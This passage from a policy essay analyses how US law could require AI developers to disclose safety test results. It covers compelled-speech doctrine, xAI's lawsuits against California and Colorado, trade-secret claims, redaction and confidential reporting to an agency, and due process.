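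Developers probably would not stop testing, because they need to know what a model can do before they can sell it, write filters for it or defend themselves after an accident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym on a prototype it never planned to release, so no disclosure duty prompted the test. Companies would more likely keep testing but record less, or stop short of a conclusion they would have to report. Several changes to the law could make that harder.

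A law could require each report to address specified dangers and give the conditions of each test, such as whether the filters were on, how many attempts the testers made and how long they spent. Readers could then detect a test designed to be easy, but they could not tell from those details whether the company had chosen the right test. A fixed list of dangers would also leave out new ones until officials revised it.

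An auditor can compare the public report with the company's records. The Illinois audits will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, but METR's reviews suggest it would be more useful to check whether a reader of the public version would reach the same conclusion as a reader of the full one. Congress could require auditors to answer that question and to say whether any redaction affected their findings. The company should not be able to veto the answer. Auditors can also find incidents that a company has missed, as happened by accident in Anthropic's work with METR.

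**Reports on internal use** would cover models like OpenAI's prototype, and a company could not avoid them by postponing a release. Because the reports would be confidential, a developer could be franker in them than in public. But the journalists, researchers and investors who made the Toxics Release Inventory effective would not see them, so their effect would depend on whether officials read them and followed up. Most sponsors missed the deadline under the clinical-trial law while nobody enforced it, even though the law had a public registry and large fines.

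The July FRONTIER Act does not tell judges to lower fines for companies that report problems quickly rather than hide them. If Congress added such a rule, a developer that found something alarming would have a clearer reason to report it.

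## Could the courts strike down a disclosure duty?

Companies can ask a court to block a disclosure law, as Elon Musk's xAI is trying to do in California. xAI mainly argues that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, also protects the right to say nothing, so the government needs a good reason to make a company publish information. Businesses have lost many cases of this kind, and they still have to print nutrition labels. But court rulings have been harder to predict since 2018, and whether a disclosure law survives a challenge now depends heavily on its wording.

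### Three tests for compelled speech

A judge first decides what kind of speech a law compels. That choice determines which test the government must pass, and often who wins.

| Test | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | To commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without demanding more than necessary |
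| *Zauderer* review (1985) | To factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review, according to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI.

In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule requiring lawyers who advertised that they would work for a share of the winnings to warn clients that they might still owe some costs. The Court reasoned that advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about the terms of their services.

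The Supreme Court narrowed that test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (NIFLA, 2018). California had ordered clinics that oppose abortion to post a state-written notice saying that public programmes offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

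Companies then began to argue that scientific disagreement also makes a disclosure controversial. Courts have since struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. *A True Fact Should Not Be Controversial* (Hartstein, 2025) found no consensus on what "uncontroversial" means after NIFLA, and argued that any purely factual disclosure should qualify. If courts don't accept that view, an AI company could challenge a disclosure duty by pointing out that experts disagree about nearly every catastrophic risk.

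The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, went further. A 2022 California law made large social media platforms report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, with statistics on the posts they had flagged. Leaving out required information could cost $15,000 per violation per day. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) held for a unanimous panel that these reports were not commercial speech, because they made a company reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics".

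California had replied that the law did not force any company to hold an opinion, since a platform only had to describe its existing policy. The panel did not think this made the reports commercial speech. It also rejected the idea that any information a customer might want is commercial, because a state could then make a platform reveal its managers' political affiliations. The ruling did not affect the separate duty to post terms of service, which X had not appealed.

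### The cases now in court

xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. The law lists twelve kinds of information, including the sources of the data and whether any of it is synthetic. On March 4, 2026, the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. As The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported, the judge found that the law probably compels only commercial speech, because the summaries help the public choose between models.

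California's win was narrow. Judge Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also said it was too early to know whether the law required more than necessary, and that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The judges appeared sceptical of the company, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the court had not published a decision by November 28.

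At the hearing, the judges cited two of their court's recent rulings. One, from August 2025, upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain large price increases. It treated the explanations as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to overturn that ruling, and xAI filed a brief in support. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government for its views, so the Trump administration will have to take a position on compulsory disclosure in general while Congress debates it for AI. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, an article from a legal group that opposes the Oregon law, says the Court goes on to hear 70% to 75% of cases in which it makes such a request.

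The other ruling may be the best guide to an AI safety law. On November 9, 2026, a divided panel considered two California climate laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. The panel let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the First Amendment probably bars the state from requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or to publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. The judges objected that a risk report calls for predictions about matters such as future laws and lawsuits, and for value judgments on a politically contested subject.

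The training-data and climate rulings are preliminary, and the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind only courts in its own region. xAI also sued Colorado on April 9, 2026 over a law on discrimination by AI systems, partly because the law compels disclosures, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Neither xAI lawsuit challenges SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but legal experts told Transformer that a broad ruling for xAI in the California case could undermine those laws too (*The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*).

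### Publishing test results

A developer that reports its model completed a simulated cyberattack in 6 of 10 attempts is stating a fact about its own product, as a manufacturer does when it reports its factories' emissions. The report also helps customers compare models, which is why Bernal treated the training-data summaries as commercial speech. A duty to publish such results would therefore probably face intermediate scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit and have a good chance of surviving it.

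xAI's own complaint helps to make this case. It argues that consumers care little about training data because they are "far more interested in evaluating how an end-product performs", as National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026) quotes it. Safety tests measure how the end product performs.

The duty would be harder to defend for a model that a company uses only internally. Because nobody outside the company can buy the model, a judge might decide that the report is unrelated to a sale and apply strict scrutiny. The state laws avoid this problem by letting companies report on internal use confidentially.

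The outlook could change if the Supreme Court rules for the drug industry. xAI argues in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that intermediate scrutiny applies only when the government restricts commercial speech or corrects a seller who is already advertising. If the justices agreed, a duty to publish results would face strict scrutiny even if it covered only facts. xAI warns that, under the Oregon ruling, states could demand almost any fact about a product, including why Hermès prices its handbags as it does. A safety law can answer that objection better than a pricing law, because it protects people from physical danger as well as satisfying their curiosity.

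### Publishing an opinion of the danger

Of the three duties, a duty to publish the company's own judgment of catastrophic risk is the most vulnerable to a court challenge. Like the climate-risk reports, it requires predictions about uncertain events, and the government defines the risk. The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which can mix facts with such judgments.

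Their defenders could point out that developers write their own safety frameworks and need not reach any particular conclusion, but the *X Corp.* panel gave a similar argument little weight. A better defence is that courts have accepted some duties to give reasons. The Oregon law requires drug companies to describe in narrative form what led them to raise a price, and Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule on why companies buy back their own shares. A developer's reasons for releasing a model likewise concern its own business decision, so a law might safely require them even if it could not require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

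Under strict scrutiny, few judges would deny that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether a milder measure would work. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure instead, according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026). A company challenging a federal law would argue that the government already has a voluntary scheme in Order 14409 and a voluntary accord.

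Congress could answer with evidence that voluntary disclosure has failed, such as companies' patchy record on the Biden-era promises and model cards published weeks after the models were released. Putting that evidence into hearings and formal findings before passing the law would help. California lost part of the climate case because it submitted no evidence that making companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions would reduce those emissions.

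Legislators can also replace many requests for judgments with requests for facts. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to do this and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. For example, a law could ask whether the company tested for biological danger, what threshold it set and whether the model crossed that threshold, instead of asking how great the danger is. Congress could place any remaining duty to give an opinion in its own section and state that the rest of the law stands if a court strikes that section down. California didn't separate the duties clearly enough, so a trial judge must now decide whether the emissions reports that survived can stand without the part that did not.

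### Reporting in confidence to an agency

Of the three duties, a duty to report facts confidentially to an agency is the least likely to be struck down. It doesn't require the company to deliver a message to the public, and businesses routinely give regulators confidential information. A court that struck down a duty to publish might also suggest confidential reporting as a milder alternative.

Confidentiality does not protect every disclosure duty, though. A California law on children's online safety required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to give the assessments to the attorney general on request. Although the law kept the assessments out of public records, the Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement in 2024. In a passage quoted by AEI, a conservative think tank, the court said the requirement "deputizes covered businesses into serving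 as censors for the State". Testing whether a model can design a pathogen has less to do with censorship, but the case shows that a company can object to forming an opinion for the government even if the public never reads it.

In 2021 the Supreme Court also struck down a California rule requiring charities to report the names of their major donors confidentially to the attorney general. The ruling, *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, rested on donors' freedom of association, which disclosing a hacking score does not affect. But the justices noted that the state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential forms online and had made little use of the forms in its investigations. A challenger could make the same arguments against an AI office that stored reports carelessly or never read them.

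Older disclosure laws worked because outsiders could read the reports, which they can't do if the reports are confidential. Congress can preserve some of that outside scrutiny by requiring companies to publish factual results and to send their risk judgments and sensitive details confidentially to the government.

### Trade secrets

Companies also argue that publication destroys trade secrets, and that the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before they could sell a product. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' applications and could publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that whether the government had taken them depended on what a company could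 reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so using or publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After Congress changed the law in 1978, companies that submitted data in return for permission to sell knew what the agency might do with it, so they had no claim. A company with a valid claim could normally seek compensation but could not stop the programme.

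An AI statute should therefore state from the start what the agency will publish, what it will keep secret and for how long. Safety results are also less valuable to competitors than Monsanto's data, which a rival could use to get a similar pesticide approved. A rival cannot use one model's test scores to show that a different model is safe. Testing methods, safeguard designs and plans for unreleased models are more sensitive than safety results.

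The law on this point may also change soon. The drug industry says the Ninth Circuit rejected its trade-secret claim because drugs are a highly regulated business, in which companies cannot expect to keep secrets. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, the Supreme Court has been asked to decide whether that reasoning is right. Even if the Court accepts it, it would help Congress little at first, because frontier AI is not yet highly regulated. In 2002 another federal appeals court stopped Massachusetts from making cigarette companies hand over ingredient lists that the state could publish, even though tobacco was already heavily regulated.

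xAI made a trade-secret claim against AB 2013 too. It failed at this stage because the company had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, so a company that described its secrets more precisely might do better.

### Results that could help attackers

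Criminals could do little with most test scores, but they could use a prompt that defeats a model's filters, or a list of attacks its monitoring misses, within hours. Lawmakers have three ways to keep such details secret.

The three state laws already let developers redact sensitive details. A federal law could add a reviewer to settle disputes and a deadline for publishing the redacted details, such as when the company has fixed the flaw. Redaction also helps in court, because the government can show that it requires companies to publish no more than necessary. But if companies could redact nearly everything, the government would struggle to argue that the reports inform anyone.

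Developers can file the full disclosure confidentially with the government and publish a redacted version. A collection of every developer's worst findings would attract foreign spies, so the statute should set security standards for the office that holds it. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority already commit a crime.

**Exemption from public-records requests.** Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but officials would have to defend that exemption case by case. Congress can write a specific exemption into the AI statute. An exemption enacted since 2009 works only if it cites the relevant paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act, so a general promise of confidentiality would not be enough. The exemption should cover what companies submit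 but not the agency's own rules. Otherwise, the government could use it to hide documents like the framework that Protect Democracy is suing to see.

### Voluntary schemes and due process

A voluntary scheme compels nobody to speak, so Order 14409 is safe from the speech challenge as long as developers can refuse without consequences. If officials punish a refusal, a company could argue that the scheme is compulsory in practice. It could also invoke the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee, which generally requires the government to give notice and a fair hearing before depriving anyone of property.

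The closest precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a naval base in Oregon. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should have told the company about the unclassified evidence against it and let it respond, even though the order rested on national security.

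Anthropic could have made a similar argument about the June export directive. The company had products on the market and almost no time to comply, and it says it saw no written evidence. The government could have replied that an emergency justified acting first and holding a hearing later, which courts sometimes allow. That reply would have grown weaker as the shutdown went on.

Secret criteria raise a further problem because due process also requires laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. Companies can challenge a vague statute on the same principle. In the Colorado case, xAI claims that the law is unconstitutionally vague because it leaves key terms undefined. A federal disclosure law that didn't define "severe risk" or "loss of control" would be open to the same claim.

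OpenAI would have had more trouble challenging the delay to GPT-5.6. Officials sent the company no order that a judge could cancel, and Order 14409 gives companies no enforceable rights. OpenAI would have had to prove that officials threatened it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech, but a court would have to extend that ruling to cover pressure on a developer to delay its own product. A developer that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release has little reason to sue.
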